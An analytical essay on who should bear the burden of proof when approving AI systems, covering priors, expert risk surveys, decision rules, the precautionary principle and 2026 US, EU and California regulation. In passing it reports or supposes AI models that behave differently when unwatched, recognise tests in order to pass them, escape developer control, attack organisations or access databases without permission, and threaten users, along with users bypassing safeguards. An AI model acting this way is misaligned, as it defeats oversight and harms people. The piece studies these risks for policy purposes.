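Objective Bayesians hold that a person's background knowledge, properly used, determines the prior. *Two Dogmas of Strong Objective Bayesianism* (Bandyopadhyay and Brittan, 2010) cites the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who held that anyone in the same state of knowledge must assign the same probabilities.

Jaynes had a good reply to puzzles like the cube factory. He argued that someone who knows nothing about the scale should want a prior that gives the same answer whether they measure sides, areas or volumes. A prior that gives equal probability to each doubling in size does this. But it also gives infinite weight to ever smaller cubes, so somebody has to specify the smallest cube the factory can make. The chance that a cube's side is at most half a metre is 85 percent if the smallest cube is one centimetre across, and 90 percent if it is one millimetre across.

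Jeffreys found a more general rule, in which the prior for a failure rate θ is proportional to √I(θ). The Fisher information I(θ) measures how well the test can distinguish θ from nearby rates. For a pass-or-fail test, this gives 1 ÷ √(θ(1 − θ)). Rewriting the failure rate in other units leaves the answer unchanged, which solves part of the puzzle. However, the prior depends on the experiment, so two labs that know exactly the same things about the model can get different priors. In the example above, the Jeffreys prior gives the claim that the rate is at most 0.07 percent a probability of 1.7 percent if a lab records the outcome of each request, but 50 percent if it records only whether each day had a failure.

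Bandyopadhyay and Brittan's own objection is that nobody has defined "the same background information" without assuming the conclusion to be proved. In an example they discuss from Jakob Bernoulli, one of three ships has sunk. Indifference gives each ship a one-third probability of being the one that sank, but anyone who remembers that one ship was old and in bad shape should suspect it. Likewise, A and B could read the same file and disagree about which parts bear on the new system. B might count another developer's misbehaving model as relevant when A does not. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had hoped that logic would fix a unique probability, later accepted that many belief functions were permissible.

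The statistician José Bernardo makes the more modest claim that scientists should report the result from a standard reference prior next to the result from their own prior.

Bernardo does not require anyone to adopt the reference prior as a belief, so the objections above weaken his proposal less than Jaynes's. A regulator could use the reference prior for failure rates that come from repeated tests. It would not settle the dispute between A and B over whether this system is dangerous, because nobody has defined a repeatable experiment for that single claim.

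### How far informed people differ on AI catastrophe

If logic does not supply a prior, expert opinion might at least narrow the range. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade one another. The organisers could not reward anyone after an extinction for having predicted it, so they rewarded participants partly for predicting one another's forecasts.

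The median AI expert put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, and three-quarters of superforecasters put it at 1 percent or less. Few participants changed their minds, according to the tournament's report, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

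In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together a sceptical group and a concerned group to find out why they disagreed about AI risk. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives their estimates as 0.1 and 25 percent. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that learning the answer by 2030 to one of the most informative short-term questions the groups identified could be expected to close only about one percentage point of a gap of roughly 20. The groups were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group a 40 percent chance, that AI would severely harm humanity over the next thousand years, such as by causing a major fall in population.

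The odds for a 25 percent probability are 333 times the odds for a 0.1 percent probability. If both groups interpret new evidence the same way, that ratio doesn't change, although enough favorable evidence could bring both groups' estimates below a regulator's limit.

A more recent exercise is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, looking five years ahead. The top level, catastrophic, began at one million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to things like democracy.

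The experts' average estimates gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments took no further measures. Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, ranked highest at 21.5 percent. With practical, cost-effective measures, that estimate fell to 12 percent, but no risk fell below 5 percent.

The experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes are, which these averages don't show. Saeri and colleagues found these likelihoods hardest to calibrate where there is no historical base rate. They also warn that experts who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried. The numbers are not comparable with the tournament's, because $100 billion in losses is a far lower threshold than extinction.

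*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), a newer survey, separates disagreement about the pace of AI progress from other sources of disagreement. It collected forecasts in May and June 2026 of the chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put this chance at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. Regulators can observe the pace of progress, so that part of the prior should become easier to agree on. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about smaller AI disasters, putting the chance of one with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 70 percent, compared with 62 percent for experts.

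Estimates also vary widely depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares a 2023 survey of AI researchers with the audience at a Harvard event. The researchers' median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 percent, while the audience's was about 50 percent. The researchers' mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high figures. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists 2026 estimates of about 50 percent from one researcher and, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown, 70 percent within three years from another.

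Most of these people agree about what AI can do today. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments from a long-running podcast and compared over 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and in what they thought would cause what. Podcast guests are not a random sample, but the finding fits the adversarial collaboration's failure to bring the groups together. It also suggests that another test of a model's present abilities would do less to settle the disagreement than evidence about how dangerous behaviour arises.

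*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried experts knew the least about basic AI safety concepts. Ignorance may explain some of their confidence, but people who already find the subject alarming are also more likely to read about it.

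All these surveys concern AI as a whole. A regulator needs the probability that a particular system is dangerous, and would have to make further assumptions to estimate that from the surveys.

### Whether such estimates should count at all

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They argue that, to be legitimate, a government has to be able to justify its restrictions to the people affected, and that it should not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, and they argue that each fails for extinction from AI.

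Inductive estimates of AI risk rely on past cases, but there is no suitable reference class. Deductive estimates rely on a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and its governance. That leaves subjective estimates, which rely on the forecaster's judgement and differ by orders of magnitude.

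Narayanan and Kapoor show that a good track record is weak evidence that someone can forecast rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1 percent. That forecaster may overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet with a common scoring rule it would take around 100 million forecasts to be reasonably sure of telling the two apart. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that make them.

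The argument is convincing against a government that cites one expert's 10 percent as if it were a measurement. Forecasters reply that policymakers still make such judgements when they leave out the numbers. Calling a risk "negligible" is itself a forecast, and a vague word is harder to check than a number. Changes in a forecast can also be useful. On the prediction site Metaculus, the probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent in February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. This is a fair defence of forecasting in general, but the Ukraine question had a short deadline and plenty of news, so the example does little to show that anyone can forecast extinction.

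A second reply, from a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is that if the estimates are unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that they would increase the risk, as the essay claims. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that those who want to restrict others must provide the evidence. This rule about the burden of proof needs a separate defence, because unreliable estimates do not support it by themselves.

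Their principle of legitimacy can count against approval as well as refusal. Refusing a system limits the developer's freedom, but approving it exposes bystanders who had no say to risk, based on a belief in its safety that some of them can reasonably reject. A regulator has to do one or the other, so it needs a way to decide that does not depend on a single contested prior.

### Sets of priors

One option is to use a set of priors containing every starting probability the regulator considers reasonable. The regulator updates each prior on the test results and acts only if all the posteriors fall on the same side of the limit. If the set runs from A's 1 percent to B's 50 percent and the limit is 1 percent, the regulator acts only if A's and B's posteriors are both above 1 percent or both below it.

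| Test result | Probability of danger | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.11% to 9.5% | none |
| Two passes | 0.011% to 1.1% | none |
| Three passes | 0.001% to 0.12% | approve |
| One failure | 15% to 95% | refuse |

Under the every-reasonable-prior test for jurors, a regulator would approve a system only if the evidence supports approval on every reasonable prior, and refuse it only if the evidence supports refusal on every one. When reasonable priors lead to different decisions, the test gives no verdict and the regulator needs a default.

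Evidence can settle an approval decision even if it doesn't bring the officials closer together. Before testing they are 49 percentage points apart, and after a failure they are about 79 points apart, but they now agree that the system should stay off the market.

Like the jurors' test, this approach has a weakness: the most extreme prior in the set determines how much evidence is required. A developer needs two passes if the most pessimistic prior is 25 percent and three if it is 70 percent. Field cites a researcher, Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimate of 99 percent for AI as a whole would require five. If the set includes someone who is certain of danger, no amount of evidence will lead to approval.

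A regulator could leave out extreme views, for instance by keeping only the middle half of a panel's estimates. But the choice of panel would then determine how many passes are required. With the tournament's estimates, the highest one kept would be 12 percent for AI experts, which requires two passes, and 1 percent for superforecasters, which requires one.

### Minimax loss and minimax regret

Minimax rules do not require priors. An official using minimax loss chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An official using minimax regret calculates how much worse each option's outcome would be than the best one available in the same circumstances, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

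The two rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose an official is deciding whether to approve a medical AI system, and a foreign company will release a similar one either way. Rejecting the system would then prevent little harm, even if it is dangerous.

| Loss | Approve | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| If the system is dangerous | 100 | 99 |
| If the system is safe | 0 | 10 |

Minimax loss leads to refusal, because the worst possible loss is 99 from refusing and 100 from approving. Minimax regret leads to approval, because the official could regret approving by at most 1 and refusing by as much as 10. Minimax regret seems more sensible here, since few people would deny patients a useful product to reduce a loss from 100 to 99. However, it has the well-known defect that adding a third option nobody would choose can change which of the first two ranks higher.

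In A and B's case, a correct decision carries no loss, so the two rules give the same answer. Without a test, the official refuses every system under both rules, because a false approval carries a loss of 99 and a false refusal a loss of only 1. With a test, the official can plan how many passes to require by comparing the expected losses.

| Passes required | Expected loss if dangerous | Expected loss if safe |
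|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 0.05 |
| Two | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Three | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Four | 0.01 | 0.19 |

Three passes give the smallest worst case, 0.14, and the official can choose this standard without knowing what A or B believes. If a false approval were 999 times worse than a false refusal, four passes would give the smallest worst case.

Ignoring beliefs also means ignoring evidence about how common danger is. If the losses and the test were the same, a braking camera from a product line with an excellent safety record would need the same three passes as an unfamiliar general-purpose model. The official could correct this by minimising the worst expected loss over a set of priors, but would then have to decide which priors to include.

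Even the pure version needs a list of possibilities, and writing that list gives someone as much power as setting the prior. For example, if someone adds a dangerous system that recognises the test and always passes, any plan that could lead to approval risks the full loss of 99, and the official goes back to refusing everything.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, thinks a single probability mixes up two kinds of uncertainty: randomness and ignorance. He asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die with three visible faces. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three faces are unknown. Three reasonable questions about the next roll have different answers:

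- The evidence that a star will come up covers one face in six, so the *belief* in a star is 17 percent.
- Only two faces are known to be blank, so the *plausibility* of a star is four in six, or 67 percent.
- One of the three visible faces has a star, so a reasonable estimate of its *probability* is 33 percent.

The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance. If someone turned over the hidden faces, all three numbers would become the same.

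Lohn proposes that experts divide their confidence among catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance. An expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25 percent might assign these 25, 75 and 0 percent, which expresses thorough knowledge of the risk, or 0.1, 0.3 and 99.6 percent, which expresses almost no knowledge. Lohn shows that the sceptical and concerned groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05 percent, even though their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. They would then disagree about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much they do not know.

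Separating belief from plausibility lets a regulator learn more from experts, but it helps less in reaching a verdict. If the law requires the *plausibility* of danger to be below 1 percent, hardly any new system will qualify, because so much about it is unknown. If the law requires the *belief* in danger to be below 1 percent, an official could approve a system that nobody has tested. Choosing between these standards comes close to choosing who bears the burden of proof.

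The regulator would also have to choose how to combine experts' judgments. Lohn gives the example of two experts, one 15 percent confident that a catastrophe will happen and the other 20 percent. If the rest of their confidence is ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32 percent. If the rest is confidence that no catastrophe will happen, the combined belief is 3 or 4 percent, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results, that no rule is always best, and that experts may be no more accurate about belief and plausibility than about probability, since both require them to put numbers on things they do not know.

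### The worst prior consistent with what people agree on

Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have developed conservative Bayesian inference, a method for assessing safety-critical software that requires less agreement about the prior. Assessors state only the part of a prior that they can defend, then calculate with the least favourable complete prior that fits it. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues have applied the method to road tests of self-driving cars.

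Suppose the assessors agree that there is a probability θ that the system's failure rate is no higher than ε. They want to claim that the rate is no higher than a less demanding limit, p. The least favourable prior puts the probability θ exactly at ε, where a good system gains least from a clean record. It puts the rest just above p, where an unacceptable system is most likely to pass. After n tests without a failure, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

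θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the assessors are 90 percent sure that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000, and the law allows one in 1,000. After 100 clean tests, their confidence that the system meets the legal limit is 90.8 percent, nearly all of which they had before testing. To reach 99 percent, they need about 2,700 clean tests. If they could agree on only 50 percent at the start, they would need about 5,100, and if they could agree on only 10 percent, about 7,500. If they could not agree on any positive figure, no number of tests would be enough.

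If the agreed part is right, the method does not overstate how much a clean record adds, and it protects the public from an optimistic choice of prior. In conventional software, that part can come from evidence about how engineers designed and checked the program. Developers of large AI models have much less evidence of this kind because they train the model rather than write its behaviour line by line. A and B would probably disagree about θ for the same reasons they disagree about danger. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use.

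### Who bounds the set

Someone has to decide which priors, possibilities or partial agreements count as reasonable, and each candidate has a drawback. Developers know the most about their systems but want approval. Safety researchers know the arguments for danger, but many entered the field because they already found those arguments convincing. Superforecasters have good track records, but on shorter-term and more ordinary questions. A legislature has the authority to choose on behalf of the people who bear the risk, but it would have to rely on one of the other groups for expertise.

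The most workable arrangement is probably for the legislature to decide who sits on a panel and for the panel to set the bounds before anyone sees the test results. Members could propose any prior, but would have to defend it in writing with reasons specific to the kind of system under review, not just a general estimate for AI as a whole. This would stop officials from widening or narrowing the bounds to get the verdict they wanted, though the bounds still wouldn't be neutral.

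At a loss ratio of 99, only a prior above about 90 percent still justifies refusal after three passes. The panel would therefore only have to decide whether someone had made a reasonable case for a prior that high, rather than settle every disagreement.

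## Who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive

When the priors in a set lead to different decisions, the burden of proof determines whether a system is approved. How often this happens depends on how much testing the regulator can do. Suppose the priors range from A's 1 percent to B's 50 percent, and the office can run only two tests on each system. A safe system passes both about 90 percent of the time. Two passes are enough to persuade A but fall just short of persuading B, and after any other result both officials refuse. Since no result persuades both, the office rejects every system if developers bear the burden. If the regulator bears it, 90 percent of safe systems go on sale, along with 1 percent of dangerous ones.

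With five tests, A and B disagree about only 2 percent of safe systems and 1 percent of dangerous ones, so the burden of proof matters much less. For the most serious risks from frontier models, regulators are closer to the two-test case.

Delay has the same effect as missing evidence. An understaffed regulator that does nothing approves a model if the rules allow its sale unless an official objects, and refuses it if the rules require permission first.

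At a loss ratio of 99, approving systems when the evidence is inconclusive does less harm than refusing them only if fewer than 1 percent of them are dangerous. A and B would disagree about that share too, but a legislature can settle the question once, in public, for a whole class of systems.

### The case for putting the burden on developers

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a company should have to show that certain risks are below limits set by a regulator before it develops or deploys a high-risk AI system. Its example limits are one in 100,000 for a loss of control over AI systems, one in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and one in 1,000 for an economic shock that society is unprepared for. A real limit would need a time period, since one in 100,000 per year is much looser than one in 100,000 per century.

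The developer would draw its evidence from the system's behaviour, internal workings and training. It would also have to show that it could keep the model secure and respond to an emergency. One proposed test uses models that behave identically on a chosen set of inputs, although some have learned to ignore instructions when they infer that nobody is watching. The developer has to identify those models by examining the internals of the whole set. If it cannot, it has little basis for claiming that its tools would reveal a deceptive model.

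Wasil and colleagues rely mainly on precedent. American nuclear regulators require reactor designers to show that core damage would occur less than once in 10,000 years, and makers of infant cribs often have to supply evidence of safety too. They also quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, and Feynman objected to taking reassurance from the fact that those flights had returned safely. If developers bore the burden of proof, similarly unexplained behaviour in an AI system would count against it even if it had done no harm so far.

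Two further arguments for placing the burden on the developer are that it knows far more about its model than anyone else does, and that it profits from the release while other people bear much of the risk. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and other groups complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do".

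Developers know more about their systems than regulators do. That is a good reason to make them produce evidence, but a weaker reason to rule against them when the evidence is inconclusive. Lawyers separate the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuasion, and a legislature could also do so by ordering developers to run and disclose tests while still making the regulator prove danger. But a developer would then benefit from any question it managed not to investigate, whereas if it had to prove safety, gaps in its evidence would count against it.

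The argument from profit mostly supports making developers pay for tests and compensate victims. It justifies requiring proof in advance only where the damage would exceed the company's assets or leave nobody to compensate. The nuclear precedent is also imperfect, because reactor engineers can estimate the risk of core damage by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, while AI developers have no comparable list of parts and failures.

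### Whether the burden amounts to a ban

Critics reply that nobody knows what would prove a frontier model safe, so a rule requiring proof would in effect ban such models. The limit of one in 100,000 shows why they worry. With the test in the opening example, A would need four passes to reach it and B would need six, but dangerous systems that recognise the test again limit how much repeated passes can help. If just one in 100,000 dangerous systems recognised the test, B would stay above the limit however many times it passed.

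Wasil and colleagues concede part of this. In 2024 they knew of no research on model internals that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and they knew of few formal guarantees for frontier systems.

Supporters of placing the burden on developers can answer that if nobody can show that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, the public has good reason not to want it released. This argument is persuasive when the harm could be enormous and someone has described a plausible way for it to happen. It is less persuasive as a general rule, because no developer can list and rule out every conceivable danger from a braking camera either.

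The regulator could also approve only part of what the developer asks for. When Anthropic first introduced its Mythos model in 2026, it gave access only to a select group of users, and a regulator could require the same. Limiting access reduces the risk that criminals misuse a model, but it does much less about a model that escapes its developer's control, which could do harm before any release.

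Withholding approval also causes deaths. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine on 2 December 2020 and the FDA followed on 11 December, when more than 2,000 Americans were dying of the disease each day. Few doses were available at first, so the nine-day gap caused far fewer deaths than that figure might suggest, but it did cause some. People who die waiting for a product are harder to identify than people the product injures, so officials hear less about them and may become too cautious.

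*White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also warns that a licensing process could protect existing companies from competition, because large companies can afford it and new ones may not. The institute would rather let practitioners develop industry standards from experience. That approach is reasonable when mistakes are small and frequent, but it is poorly suited to preventing a catastrophe that would be unacceptable even once.

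### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy, guides governments when they suspect a danger but cannot prove it. A weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments must not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. The declaration's wording leaves open which measures to take and who has to prove what.

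In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners issued the Wingspread Statement, a strong form of the precautionary principle. It calls for precautions against any activity that threatens health or the environment, even when cause and effect are not fully established, and says that the activity's proponent "should bear the burden of proof".

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form, applied consistently, forbids every option. Suppose a medical AI system might misdiagnose patients in ways that testing has not revealed. The strong form prohibits its use until the developer proves it safe. But patients might die if hospitals go without the system, because doctors will miss diseases that it would have caught. Nobody has proved that refusing approval is safe, so the strong form prohibits refusal too. Sunstein argues that people miss this because they look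 at the risks of the new thing and overlook those of going without it.

Nassim Taleb and colleagues argued in 2014 for a restricted version of the strong form, in which proponents have to prove safety only where an activity could cause ruin, meaning widespread harm from which there is no recovery. This gives the regulator a reason to treat approval and refusal differently, which the unrestricted version lacks, because a regulator can later approve a model it refused but nobody can reverse an extinction. The regulator would still need to estimate probabilities, because someone could claim that refusing AI also risks ruin, for example by leaving humanity without a defence against a future pandemic. The regulator would then have to judge how plausible each risk was.

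### How much evidence a government needs before it regulates

Legislators also have to decide how much evidence of danger to require before they regulate at all. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI developers take safety precautions, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

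Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. A developer can fairly easily train a model not to make hostile remarks about an ethnic group, but researchers are more likely to miss the subtler biases it may still express. There is also no record of a disaster that has not happened yet, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded.

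Casper and colleagues add that industries have often exploited high evidential standards. Companies facing regulation over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change funded or promoted doubt about the science, then argued that governments should wait. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues print this quotation alongside a passage from the Lofgren letter and 1965 congressional testimony on tobacco, and ask readers to guess the source of each.

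The resemblance is striking, but all the historical cases they chose involved dangers that turned out to be real. People who asked for more evidence about a false alarm would have made much the same argument, and they would have been right. Their argument about who controls the evidence is stronger because it does not depend on the history.

Casper and colleagues also criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and colleagues wanted a high evidential standard for "highly committal" policies. The article did not initially disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies. Readers should have known about these ties, but they do not refute the article's position, which is compatible with what Casper and colleagues propose. They want early rules to focus on identifying and studying risks, and set out 15 goals for such rules.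 They found that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do substantially more.

Officials need less agreement to adopt rules that produce evidence than to adopt rules that restrict products. At a loss ratio of 99, both A and B gain from testing. The earlier calculation showed this for B, and a single test lowers A's expected loss by about 0.84 units. An official who put the probability of danger at only 0.1 percent would still gain a little from one test. All three would therefore vote for a law requiring a sufficiently cheap test, even though they would disagree about approving an untested system.

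### California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow their own plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. Developers do not need permission to release a model, so they can release one even if the evidence about it is inconclusive. To seek penalties, the state must show that the developer broke the law, for instance by misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

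*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, presents the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench bad policies if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 relies on companies to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and on public bodies to check the companies' claims. The report describes the law as a first step and argues that California should improve its ability to evaluate models. It also notes that in the law's first year, models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and got into external databases without permission. The 2024 claim that such risks were hypothetical is therefore out of date, at least for cyberattacks.

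The EU AI Act also lets developers release general-purpose models without advance approval, but they have to assess and reduce "systemic" (large-scale) risks. The Act explicitly presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses such risks. The extra duties apply unless the developer offers "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model does not pose them, so a developer whose arguments are inconclusive still has to meet those duties.

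Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories define in advance what level of risk they will accept, justify that choice, and go ahead with a model only if it meets their own criteria. They also send the European Commission a report on the model. The developer therefore has the burden of making a case, but largely writes the standard for judging it. As a check on this, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

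### The American framework and the order against Anthropic

No American statute requires federal approval of an AI model. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agencies were to use a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models the order covered. The order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A commentary in Just Security, a legal publication, pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from Congress.

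Formally, then, developers did not have to prove anything. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, so the company shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It had seen the technique used to find a few minor, already known software flaws, and said that other public models could find them without a bypass. It also said that the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards before release. Anthropic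 had an obvious interest in giving this account, but outsiders had no government report to compare it with.

The government lifted the controls at the end of June, after private talks. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its future frontier models to test before release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Another developer would struggle to test a model against that standard.

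OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly, but at the government's request it limited the 26 June release to a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad launch about two weeks later. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that these steps together amount to licensing, because a company that declines to volunteer can expect to suffer for it.

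In practice, this places the burden on developers without telling them how to meet it. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner could not say which models the framework covered or who had access to it (*The Many Open Questions*, Lawfare, 2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the approvals an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

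*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026) argues that the current arrangement is more dangerous than an FDA for AI would be. Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and opposes FDA-style approval of AI. But the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds, give reasons and allow appeals, whereas under the current arrangement for frontier models, "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". The Center for American Progress, which is on the left, also wants Congress to replace the arrangement with a law. That two such different institutions agree is decent evidence that the complaint is not just partisan.

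The secrecy also makes it hard to know what a clearance means. Weeks after the government restored Mythos 5, the model attacked real organisations during AISI's July exercise. The June dispute was about users bypassing safeguards, so officials may have read their evidence correctly. But the attack shows why a hospital or a bank would want to know which dangers officials had considered.

### The bills before Congress

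*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three substantial bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but the bills assign the burden of proof differently.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would prohibit developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. If the evidence of a model's safety were inconclusive, the model would presumably stay off the market, as a drug would. Independent organisations, rather than government employees, would carry out the tests.

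Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent testers, but it still lacks the binding federal safety standards wanted by the groups that wrote to Senate leaders in September. A model would go ahead unless the government found a reason to intervene. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July 2026 version mainly aimed to make developers' work visible through transparency reports, incident reports and annual audits of the larger companies, with an emergency power in reserve.

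The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, combines the two approaches. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any release, including internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, so the developer would bear the burden of proof on whatever those standards covered. The Commerce Secretary could also block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, but would need some grounds for thinking so. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improved. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills.

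### Who would have to go to court

Senate leaders are negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would let the government stop certain models it judged unsafe and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. By mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have.

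Anthropic has proposed nearly the reverse. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Under the bill, independent evaluators would assess developers and their models, and would have to report a catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing. But Commerce could not block a model on its own authority. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the department would have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The risk would have to involve at least $1 billion of damage or about 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

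Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the draft bill would have a judge decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. American courts often give weight to an agency's technical findings, so the government would lose an advantage it usually has. The judge would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

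Much would depend on what Commerce had to prove. If it had to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not, it would lose even if the judge agreed with B that the probability of danger after one pass was 9.5 percent. That probability could be more than enough if Commerce had to show only that the model posed a serious risk. A judge who weighed the harms of blocking but not the harms of approving a dangerous system would approve too many dangerous systems.

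Anthropic has a reasonable motive for wanting a judge involved, since it has just lost two products to an unexplained letter. In June it said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process "grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Its draft would prevent any other federal agency from suspending a model. But this would also protect a developer whose model was dangerous, and the protection would apply while the court was deciding, unless the judge ordered an interim halt. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the draft's language on overriding state laws.

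A short-term emergency order would deal with much of this conflict. The government could stop a model quickly on limited evidence, but to keep it off the market, it would have to publish its reasons and persuade a court. The Center for American Progress supports a temporary power of this kind, with compulsory disclosure and judicial review. Such an order would protect the public during the first few weeks, when the evidence is thinnest, and limit what an administration can do to a company it dislikes. The court hearing would still need a rule on who bears the burden of proof.

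The table sets out who has to prove what under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who must show what | Standard | Who decides | Is the standard public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
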